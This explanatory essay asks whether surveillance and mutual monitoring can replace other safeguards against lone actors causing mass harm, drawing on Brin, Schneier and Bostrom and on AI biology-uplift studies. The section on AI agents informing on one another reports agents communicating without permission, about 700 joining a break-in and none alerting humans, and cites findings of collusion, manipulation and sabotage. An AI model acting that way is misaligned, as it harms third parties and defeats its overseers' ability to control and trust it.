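# Can surveillance and mutual monitoring replace other safeguards when individuals can cause mass harm?

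## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Mutual monitoring is an arrangement in which members of a group watch one another and can report or punish what they see. In a small community, it does much to restrain dangerous people. Villagers see one another daily, gossip, and can shame, fine or expel a member who harms others. Somebody may still commit a murder or burn down a granary before anyone steps in, but the village usually survives the worst act of a single member, and the survivors can then punish the culprit and watch more closely. Mutual monitoring can therefore fail occasionally and still keep a village tolerably safe.

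The world might not have that margin. If AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology lets one person kill millions, a single failure could do more damage than any later punishment or reform could repair. Cameras, sensors and AI also let a state or company watch far more people than any villager could know. Such watching is surveillance when its purpose is to detect or prevent harm. Writers on technology have argued since the 1980s about whether surveillance, mutual monitoring or a mixture of the two could replace the other safeguards that keep a dangerous person from causing a catastrophe.

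How much harm counts as a catastrophe is partly a matter of definition. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines the devastation of civilization as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. An attack that killed one million people would fall far below this threshold, but most of the arguments about monitoring would still apply because it would kill more people than anyone acting alone ever has.

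### What "replace" would mean

Monitoring can prevent harm in two ways. Deterrence prevents an act by making the person expect to be caught and punished for it. Interdiction stops an act already in preparation, whether or not the person fears punishment. The same camera can serve both purposes, but interdiction requires much more of the people monitoring it. A thief who thinks capture is likely may stay at home even if nobody looks at the recording until the next day. To interdict an attack, somebody has to notice the preparations, understand what they are for, and get there in time. Of the two, only interdiction can stop a person who does not mind dying. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

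The other safeguards do not depend on anyone's fear of being caught. Access limits keep dangerous materials, machines, services or knowledge out of most people's hands. Bostrom's examples from biology include background checks on staff at some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and a rule that people order synthetic DNA from a few providers instead of buying their own machines to make it. A ban is the strictest access limit, allowing the technology to nobody or almost nobody. Physical defences, such as vaccines, masks and air filters against disease, reduce the damage from an attack that goes ahead, and they work just as well if nobody had noticed the attacker.

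Monitoring can replace one of these safeguards only if relaxing that safeguard would not raise the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that access limits hold attempted attacks to two per decade and that without them there would be two hundred. Monitoring could then replace the limits only if its miss rate, the share of real attempts it fails to stop, fell to a hundredth of what it had been. This test is stricter than asking whether monitoring helps, because a system could fall far short of it and still be well worth having.

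Substitution can also be partial. Good monitoring might make it safe to stop licensing some piece of laboratory equipment without making vaccines any less necessary. The categories overlap in practice, because somebody has to check that people obey limits on access. The DNA providers in Bostrom's proposal, for example, would themselves be "closely monitored". Even someone who wants bans and distrusts surveillance needs some monitoring to enforce those bans. The dispute is over how much monitoring there should be, who should do it, and which other safeguards it could replace.

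### Three forms of monitoring

Much of the disagreement is about who sees the information. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, distinguishes three forms of monitoring.

In top-down surveillance, the familiar kind, a state or company watches everybody else, and the people it watches cannot watch it in return. Peterson and colleagues expect this to lead to abuse.

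A symmetric system combines surveillance with sousveillance, in which citizens watch officials and other powerful people. Of the three systems, it is the closest to village life, where the headman's affairs are as well known as anyone's. Peterson and colleagues think it could keep abuses in check but would destroy privacy.

In the remaining form, a decentralized network of software agents examines the data and keeps it confined. People learn of it only when a clear sign of danger, agreed in advance, appears. This report calls this triggered disclosure. Peterson and colleagues favour it because it could avoid both the abuses of top-down surveillance and the loss of privacy in a symmetric system, though they concede that it would be difficult to build. Their verdicts on all three forms are judgments about how institutions tend to behave, and they give little evidence for them at that point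 in the paper. The scheme also doesn't specify who acts on an alarm or how quickly, which matters a good deal for interdiction.

Four writers have shaped the debate. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) an "active shield" of defensive machines that would detect and counter attacks automatically. David Brin, a physicist and novelist, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged humanity in a 2000 essay for *Wired* to give up developing the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom argued in 2019 that general protection against inventions that let individuals kill on a vast scale would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

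### How near the danger is in late 2026

Drexler was writing about molecular manufacturing, a projected form of nanotechnology that would build large products with atomic precision. Nobody has built such a system. Peterson and colleagues, whose latest references date from 2017, put it "decades in the future", at the last of four levels of nanotechnology, the first of which includes ordinary chemistry and biotechnology. Their reason for reading the older arguments with present dangers in mind is that advanced nanomachines could carry out any attack that an engineered germ could, so a world safe against the machines would also be safe against the germ. But a monitoring scheme adequate for biology might be useless against molecular manufacturing.

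The danger from individuals is nearer in biology, and researchers have tried to measure it there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether AI gives novices the necessary laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. They had the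 companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The models did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Participants had trouble getting correct answers in the DNA assembly task, where the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups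 rated YouTube above any single AI model.

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are more than a year behind current ones. But participants, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project, and a monitor might notice any of these steps.

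On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (The figure of 4.16 often cited with this study is an odds ratio; accuracy rose a little more than threefold.) According to a list of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the study had 57 novices, who used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the age of the models does not explain the difference in results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is mildly encouraging for would-be monitors, since physical work is the part that other people can see.

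Most tests of newer models have not involved laboratory work. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with its new model, Beam, and some with an existing model, Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and comparing two AI models does not show how using either one compares with using no AI.

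The developers' own safety assessments are more up to date but rest more on judgment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential and to use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 is the threshold relevant to lone individuals, and the people it describes are much like the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

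In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic had said of Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it handled such models as if they did. The classification therefore does not contradict the laboratory trial, which tested earlier models. It means that Anthropic can no longer rule out serious help to amateurs. On CB-2, the failings Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 included poor strategic judgment, few new ideas, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, which fits the trouble the Boston novices had.

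Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that the company's methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The methods do look limited. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, also accepted Anthropic's conclusion but noted that only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

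These judgments also assume that safeguards are in place. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from CB-1 models low, "but still not negligible", given filters that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass those filters, and protection against theft of the models. Access to Mythos 5.2 is also limited. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable, with strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Because monitoring and access limits operate together here, an estimate of the risk with both gives little idea of the risk with monitoring alone. Neither constrains someone who uses an open-weight model, because its parameters are published and anyone with suitable hardware can run it unobserved by its developer.

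Cyberattacks seem to have come within reach of individuals sooner than biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that even lone individuals can now create threats that were impossible a year earlier. That statement was about cyberattacks and doesn't support the same conclusion about biological weapons.

The question here is about people who use AI to do harm. Anthropic separately assesses the risk of an AI system doing harm by itself, asking whether a model that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets, could pursue a goal of its own and hide what it was doing. Neighbours, police and employers have long experience of watching people, who need somewhere to work and can go to prison, but little of that experience applies to software. The case for or against monitoring people therefore has to be made without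 relying on the problem of AI systems that do harm by themselves.

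## The case for letting everyone watch everyone

David Brin's *The Transparent Society* is the best-known argument for mutual monitoring on the scale of a whole city or country. In the first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two near-future cities that have cameras on every lamp post and rooftop, and where street crime has nearly vanished. In the first city, the pictures go only to the police, while in the second, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the control room where officers watch the screens. A woman out late in the second city checks that nobody is waiting round the next corner. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter there follows the rules carefully because she knows strangers are watching her too.

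Brin calls the second arrangement reciprocal transparency, meaning that anyone who can watch others must also let others watch. He grants that readers may find both cities somewhat chilling and that he would have trouble getting used to either, but he claims that there will be no third option.

### Why the choice is who may look

The argument begins with a forecast that cameras will spread regardless of the law. When Brin was writing, engineers could already make a video unit smaller than a sugar cube, and the price of a disguised camera for watching babysitters had fallen from $2,500 to $399. Smaller devices make a ban harder to enforce, and the rich, the police and the technically skilled are best placed to evade it. Brin borrows the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the chief effect of privacy laws is to make the bugs smaller. In Salon's *Three cheers for the Surveillance Society!*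 (2004), he added that a ban on electronic tracking would push it into secret networks that outsiders could neither supervise nor discuss.

If that is right, a law against looking stops everyone except the powerful, and a society can still decide only who may look. Letting everyone look exposes both the mugger and the corrupt police chief, and each behaves better because he expects to answer for what others see. Brin bases this last step on the view that people are bad at noticing their own mistakes and that the only dependable remedy is criticism from others, which leaders especially hate to hear. He thinks science, markets and democracy work because rivals can see one another's errors and have reason to point them out.

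Brin also denies that this would end privacy, because he thinks people are protected when they can see who is watching them. Diners in a crowded restaurant can talk fairly privately because anyone who leans over to listen will be caught and embarrassed. If there were paper screens between the tables, a snoop could make a small hole and watch undetected.

The forecast is the weakest part of the argument. Brin (2010) quoted the novelist Cory Doctorow's complaint that the book was a counsel of defeat. Cameras did become tiny and cheap, but law may still affect how people use them. A reader commenting on *Privacy and Power* (2008), a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, drew a comparison with murder, which is always possible but which societies keep uncommon by imposing severe consequences on the murderer. They could impose harsher consequences for secret filming too.

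Brin's second city still needs effective laws to keep cameras out of the indoor places where it bans them and to make the police open their control room. If officials can hide a camera from the law, they can presumably hide a control room too. The reader who made the comparison with murder also saw no reason why a government would hand over access just because citizens demanded it. The restaurant example offers a partial answer, since people who can already see a good deal are better able to catch anyone who cheats. That better explains how an open society might stay open than how one would begin.

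### What the village had

Brin writes that the second city has become a "vast but easily spanned village". He is concerned with the loss of reputation in large cities. Our ancestors, he wrote in Salon, recognised people by sight and kept mental lists of whom to trust and whom to worry about, drawn from the few thousand people they ever met. In a large city most passers-by are strangers, and someone who does harm can disappear among them. Brin thinks this anonymity shelters nearly all predators. He expects machines to restore the old lists by extending people's sight and memory, so that people can find out about a stranger as quickly as a villager could once have told them.

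Christine Peterson, who later co-wrote the Foresight Institute paper favouring triggered disclosure, took the comparison further in *Nowhere to Hide?*, her review of the book for Reason. She wrote that for most of history people knew their neighbours' business in detail, and that they had little privacy until there were cities and large houses. She suggested that the anonymity of the modern city might be temporary.

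Cameras restore only part of a village's ability to monitor its members. Villagers learned about one another by living and working together, so they knew what was normal for each person and noticed when it changed. A city dweller with access to every camera can see far more people but knows almost none of them and has little reason to look. Experiments on mutual monitoring test whether people will bother to enforce rules on one another, but villagers also knew each other well enough to interpret what they saw.

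Villages can also be cruel to people who are merely different. In *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Brin accepted that a society could escape its tyrants and still have 51 per cent of its members vote openly to suppress the other 49. His remedy is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than anything else, so that people side with whoever says "mind your own business" and treat the enforcer of conformity as a bully. Such a culture might well protect eccentrics. But a society that relied on mutual monitoring to find a weapon would need people to be nosy about what is going on in the garage next door, and this culture would discourage that.

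### Tyranny, crime and mass destruction

Most of Brin's case concerns tyranny. He points out that the screens in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* let the state watch citizens but not the reverse, and that a despot needs above all to avoid being watched in return. The argument is strongest here because abuse of power usually goes on for years and involves many people, so a recording that comes too late for one victim may still protect later ones.

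His evidence on crime is weaker. Brin reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed sixty cameras, crime in and near the areas they covered fell to one seventieth of its former level, and that Glasgow recorded a drop of 68 per cent. These are before-and-after figures, with no comparison to similar places that had no cameras. King's Lynn put its cameras at known trouble spots, where crime was probably unusually high and might have fallen anyway. The British cameras sent their pictures to the police, as in Brin's first city, so even if they cut crime by as much as he believed, they are no evidence that opening the pictures to everyone would cut it further.

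Mass destruction comes up less often in the argument, and partly as a political danger. On page 206 of the book, in a passage reproduced on *David Brin's transparency page*, Brin asks the reader to imagine that terrorists had brought down both World Trade Center towers, or that others had devastated a city with a nuclear weapon or a plague. He then describes the FBI persuading a frightened public that it could have prevented the disaster if it had been able to read coded messages, and asking for new powers. The passage is a warning about what governments do after a catastrophe, and it doesn't explain how open cameras would have prevented one.

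Peterson wrote in Reason that after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used the nerve gas sarin, it was no longer enough to fly over enemy countries looking for weapons factories. Chemical and biological weapons are small, cheap and easy to hide, and a start-up company in a neighbour's garage could be making them. She wanted people to work out how to live with such weapons before panicked voters gave up their privacy and freedom.

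In his Foresight talk, Brin discussed "small kills all", meaning technology that lets a small group do enormous damage. He said Chinese intellectuals argue that only a society with strong central control can catch the one anomaly that would kill everybody. Brin replied that such societies are stable but "stupid", because nobody below can correct the people in charge. He said about 90 per cent of error detection comes from equals checking one another.

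The summary of the talk gives no basis for the 90 per cent. Even if the figure is right, it mostly covers errors that a society survives. A false scientific theory can stand for a decade before somebody refutes it, and a bad product can lose money until its maker withdraws it. Reciprocal criticism is very good at correcting such errors because it gets many attempts. That success is little evidence that people watching each other would find a concealed plot before it succeeds. Brin's point does count against the rival system, since a central agency that nobody can criticise may keep missing plots for reasons that outsiders could have explained to it.

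### Schneier's objection

Schneier (2008), in the Wired essay *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argued that equal disclosure does not equalise power. A police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases, open a record, or put the person on a secret watch list. The person gains almost nothing by asking for the officer's identification in return. Similarly, when a doctor tells a patient to undress, it doesn't help the patient to reply that the doctor should go first.

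He put the point in loose mathematical terms, with a person's existing power as the exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. In an invented example, a citizen has an exponent of 1 and a police force has an exponent of 2. If each has 10 units of information about the other, the information is worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the police. If both sides disclose twice as much, the values become 20 and 400, so an equal exchange increases the police's advantage.

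Schneier concluded that forcing government to be open is generally good and forcing ordinary people to be open is generally bad. His example was a 17-year-old murder suspect in New York who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the questioning had taken place. Once the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced a perjury charge.

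Brin replied within the year with *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He argued that if power multiplies the value of information, it also multiplies the value of secrets, and that the powerful can make the most of their advantage in a society full of secrets. Free societies have dealt with unequal power by dividing the powerful and setting them against each other: unions against management, regulators against tycoons, trial lawyers against corporations. Citizens who can't match a police force alone can join campaigning organisations, which pool their influence and raise what Brin calls their "Schneier exponent". Brin also noted that Schneier ended by praising sousveillance, and asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to be watched. He thought the powerful would decide, and that they have never let anyone stop them from watching others.

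Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008) took a third view. It held that open government and private citizens both limit the state's power, so there is no reason to trade one for the other. In the invented numbers, this would mean doubling what the citizen knows about the police while holding the police to their original 10 units, which gives 20 against 100. That is better for the citizen than Brin's 20 against 400. Brin answers that nobody can hold the police to 10, because officials will collect the other 10 in secret. If citizens meanwhile agree to rules that keep information from everyone, he argues, they may end up with nothing against 400.

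Schneier and Brin disagree mainly about whether law can restrain what a government collects. Schneier is right on the narrower point that equal disclosure does not equalise power, and Brin's reply half concedes this. It relies on courts, unions, regulators and campaigners, all of which need more than access to the camera feed. One of Schneier's readers defended Brin, arguing that a transparent society would log every search a police officer made and let anyone check the log for abuse. This would be an improvement on asking to see the officer's badge, provided that somebody with authority over the officer acts on the complaint.

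The transition is also a problem for Brin's argument. Another reader observed that cameras arrive a few at a time and that each addition shifts power towards somebody. Peterson raised a related problem in Reason. She had recently told a law-abiding friend that his decorative walking stick, which had a small sword inside, made him a felon in California. Brin expects the public to insist on better laws once everyone is visibly guilty of something, but until that happens, whoever enforces the existing laws can choose whom to prosecute.

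Schneier objects to programmes that watch everybody without a warrant or probable cause. The police could still watch a suspect under his position, but they would have little help in preventing mass harm by someone nobody has yet suspected.

### Who can make sense of the pictures

Equal access to data is little use to people who can't analyse it. In 2004 Brin put the number of cameras scanning Britain's public streets in the millions. One million cameras would produce 24 million hours of footage a day, and watching it all would take three million people, each watching one screen for an eight-hour shift. In practice the footage is useful to whoever has software to search it, computers to run the software and other records to match against the results, which usually means a government or a large company. Schneier's exponent accounts for this, since the ability to analyse data is one of the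 things that make new data valuable.

Brin saw part of the difficulty in 1998. He imagined some citizens running programs to search a crowd for one face, and others running programs to warn them of such searches. He conceded that a skilled elite would always have an advantage. The closest he comes to a solution is again pooling, since a campaigning group can hire analysts whom its members could not afford individually. This could work quite well for exposing a brutal police force, because the public knows roughly what to look for. But recognising the early stages of a biological weapon takes expertise that few campaigning groups have, and some who have it would prefer not to publish a list of the signs.

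AI could make the analysis much cheaper, but then somebody has to watch the AI.

### AI agents that inform on one another

Brin has extended his argument to AI systems. The summary of his *AIlien Minds* (March 2026) criticises plans to control AI through state regulation, kill switches or lessons in ethics, and maintains that societies already have the tools they need. In January, Brin (2026) named one of these tools as the reciprocal competition between lawyers, businesses and scientists. He argued that AI systems could hold each other accountable in the same way, and called such competition the only method that had ever tamed human predators.

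Brin had explained how this might work in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He would prefer a limited number of separate AI agents of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a small identifying core, the "soul kernel", stored in a particular piece of hardware. Anyone dealing with an agent could query its core to confirm its identity, and people, companies and other agents would refuse to do business with any that failed the check. An agent that detected and denounced another's bad behaviour would earn a reward, such as more memory or processing power. People tend to assume instead that a few large institutions will run AI, that it will spread everywhere in countless copies, or that it will merge into a single master system. Brin likens these outcomes to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively.

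Mutual monitoring is attractive because the watchers would improve along with the watched, long after human regulators had fallen behind. It also wouldn't require anyone to list every kind of misconduct in advance. Brin wrote that he didn't know whether it would work, but that he thought nothing else could.

Equals can also cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission in July 2026, that about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that none tried to alert a human. Brin could fairly object that the incident didn't test his scheme, because nobody had set these agents up as rivals or promised them anything for informing. But it is evidence against expecting agents to report one another simply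 because they can see what the others are doing. His scheme would therefore depend entirely on the rewards for informing, which would have to be worth more to an agent than whatever it could gain by joining in.

In *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?*, which announced the book, Brin (2026) said that a study called *Agents of Chaos* found that AI agents in competitive settings drift towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage. He answered that rules can restrain competition, as they have among people. But the rules people use depend on judges and referees who are not competing themselves, and he declined to say what courts or police for AI agents would look like.

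The scheme would do even less about a person who uses AI to plan an attack. Refusing to deal with unregistered agents hurts agents that need customers, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer and asks it only for advice doesn't need anyone to accept the model's identity.

### Acts that leave no afterwards

Accountability generally comes after the act. Brin describes how a thousand football supporters rampaged through the centre of Newcastle in May 1997. Detectives picked out 152 faces from the tapes and published 80 photographs, and within days they had named all of them. Brin presents this as a success for cameras, and it was, but the cameras did not stop the riot. Identifying the rioters afterwards was useful because the town still had its courts and newspapers, and anyone planning another riot had been warned. Identifying a person within days would do very little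 good if that person had released a germ that went on to kill millions.

Brin's best answer is that openness also exposes preparation. He told Gizmodo that the disasters in Michael Crichton's thrillers all happen because somebody rushes a technical feat in secret, where critics can't catch the error. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he likewise suspects that the most troubling AI projects are the secret ones. The novels are only illustrations, and they concern reckless scientists more than murderers, but the same reasoning applies to someone making a weapon. That takes time. The maker has to buy things, receive deliveries and learn techniques, and in a society where people can see a great deal of one another, any of these steps could make someone suspicious enough to call the police. Openness would then help police intercept attackers as well as deter them.

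How well this answer works depends on where the preparation happens, because homes in Brin's second city are "sacrosanct" and free from surveillance. Brin says he will not give up the privacy of home and hearth in exchange for security. Peterson's suspicious neighbour could watch the boxes go into the garage and still have no idea what the owner did with them. If a project needed a shared laboratory or a helper, other people would see some of the work, and reciprocal transparency would make it more likely that one of them spoke up. But nobody else would see a project that fitted into a spare room unless there were cameras inside the home.

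## The case for preventive surveillance by states

Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody could destroy a city with ordinary household objects. His argument implies that a society might then need cameras most inside homes, which Brin's cameras do not cover.

### "Easy nukes"

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the atomic bomb. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom considers this difficulty a matter of luck. In his "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

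Szilard would presumably try to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, and each explanation would spread the secret further. If the US government then banned nuclear research, it would have to close university physics departments without giving the reason. Some of the dismissed students would guess it and tell their friends. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery independently.

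Once the knowledge was out, the government could seize ingredients such as batteries and window panes, but pieces of glass would lie around for a long time, and no modern society can do without metal. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic version, the survivors live without electricity or glass, subject to on-the-spot executions, paid informants and police raids on homes. In the pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

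In Bostrom's scenario, hundreds of people who have never met destroy civilization by each destroying a city. He thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, since if any given person has a tiny chance of wanting to destroy a city, a population of billions will contain many who do. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", and deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every one of them. Bostrom thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million, but he gives no data for that figure.

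The story illustrates a general claim that Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis: if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for roughly the present state of affairs, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a wish to destroy.

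A weapon that is harder to make can still fit the hypothesis if it does more damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build a nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a vulnerability of civilization. But if such a group could make a germ in the same time that killed billions from a single release, he expects civilization would last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

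Nobody knows whether such a technology will ever be discovered. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that people could be close to one without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. Once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a fire that spread across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety.

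The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives that history more weight. Terrible acts already look fairly easy, and some people would like to commit them, yet they keep not happening. The essay infers that causing a catastrophe is harder than it seems, that the people who want one are less competent than others fear, or that existing precautions work better than they appear to. Any of these would be reassuring about the next few years, but less so about a technology that made catastrophe easy to cause.

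### Why Bostrom rejects the alternatives

Bostrom wants a solution that would work for any dangerous invention that might be made. He recommends several partial measures, such as screening laboratory staff, but argues that none of them would work in every case.

Secrecy fails because other people can repeat a discovery. Even if some journal editors agreed to reject dangerous papers, a frustrated author could post the work online. He calls limits on access a great way to reduce some threats, but they fail when the ingredients are already widely available or too many businesses need them. More caution among scientists does almost nothing to stop a person who intends harm, and a risk assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

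The remaining possibility is to change what people want, for example through education or better treatment of mental illness. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose 8,000 people would use a new weapon, and nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose also that the number is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or in any other tenfold range. Cutting the 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is about 8 per cent of the distance from 1 to 8,000. In the other 92 per cent of cases in which 8,000 people would be enough, 4,000 would be enough too.

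Screening is more useful when a dangerous technique is new, because perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it. Careful hiring at those laboratories could provide several years to prepare more lasting safeguards.

Bostrom's list of countermeasures leaves out physical defences. He recommends developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but he thinks this cannot solve the problem where destruction keeps its advantage over defence. His "easy nukes" thought experiment makes that limit seem natural because a city has little protection against a nuclear explosion, whereas people have more ways to protect themselves against a germ. In the thought experiment, everyone also owns the ingredients. It shows that surveillance might be the only safeguard left against a technology that is this hard to defend against and this widely available, but leaves open whether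 any real technology is both.

### The High-tech Panopticon

What remains is preventive policing, Bostrom's term for a state's capacity to detect and interdict highly illegal acts before they happen. To show what an intense version might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck. (He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of how a state might use such a system.)

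The tag has microphones and cameras that face in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted audio and video. AI programs classify the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If they detect something suspicious, they send the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest.

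People may take the tag off only in places that other sensors cover adequately, which include most indoor spaces. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

The system would close some of the gaps in Brin's scheme. A person working alone in a spare room would still be on camera. Someone using an open-weight model on a private computer, or sending coded messages, could hide little, because the tag would show the screen and the keyboard.

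In a footnote, Bostrom offers a version that relies partly on mutual monitoring. The software would send a suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would be required to watch it and vote. If at least ten thought it deserved investigation, the authorities would receive the full recording. Unlike villagers, these citizens would know nothing about the person in the clip.

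Only part of the process is speculative. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now use AI to answer everyday-language questions about video footage. An investigator who knows what to look for can therefore search a great deal of footage quickly. Bostrom's system would be harder to achieve because it would have to detect a danger that nobody has asked about.

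### When watching could work

Bostrom writes that the feasibility of stopping an attack in advance depends on how long the attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from behaviour that a society wants to allow.

His own example does badly by these standards. A person might assemble glass, metal and a battery within minutes, before an officer could finish watching the clip. The work might also look like a household repair until the last moment. The police would have more time to detect biological work. The novices in the Boston laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and a camera would have recorded all of it. But they used harmless materials and common techniques, so a machine that classified their hand movements would have had trouble telling them from students on an ordinary course.

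Bostrom considers it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could deal with a considerable share of the dangers individuals might pose. He doesn't list those dangers or test the claim against any real detection system. The share could be much smaller if dangerous work usually looks like permitted work.

Surveillance also faces a version of Szilard's difficulty. Somebody has to train the software to recognise a dangerous arrangement of glass and metal, and an officer who reviews the alarm has to know enough to recognise it too. A small team might train the software in secret, but a worldwide system would need many officers, and each of them, along with Bostrom's random citizens, would learn roughly what the dangerous arrangement was.

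### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom writes that the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140. He gives no breakdown of the $140, which is a target price, not an estimate of the system's cost.

At $140 per person, surveillance of everyone would cost about 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of that year's output of roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1 per cent after adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be $1.15 trillion, but the economy has grown enough that this is about 1 per cent of output even at market rates.

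A recent estimate of the cost of AI analysis provides a check on whether $140 is realistic. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI watch all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumed that a model would look at one frame every ten seconds, that each frame would use 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies measure and price what a model reads), and that a million tokens would cost ten cents. At that rate, one camera produces 3.15 million frames a year, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost about $315. The total for 100 million cameras is about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

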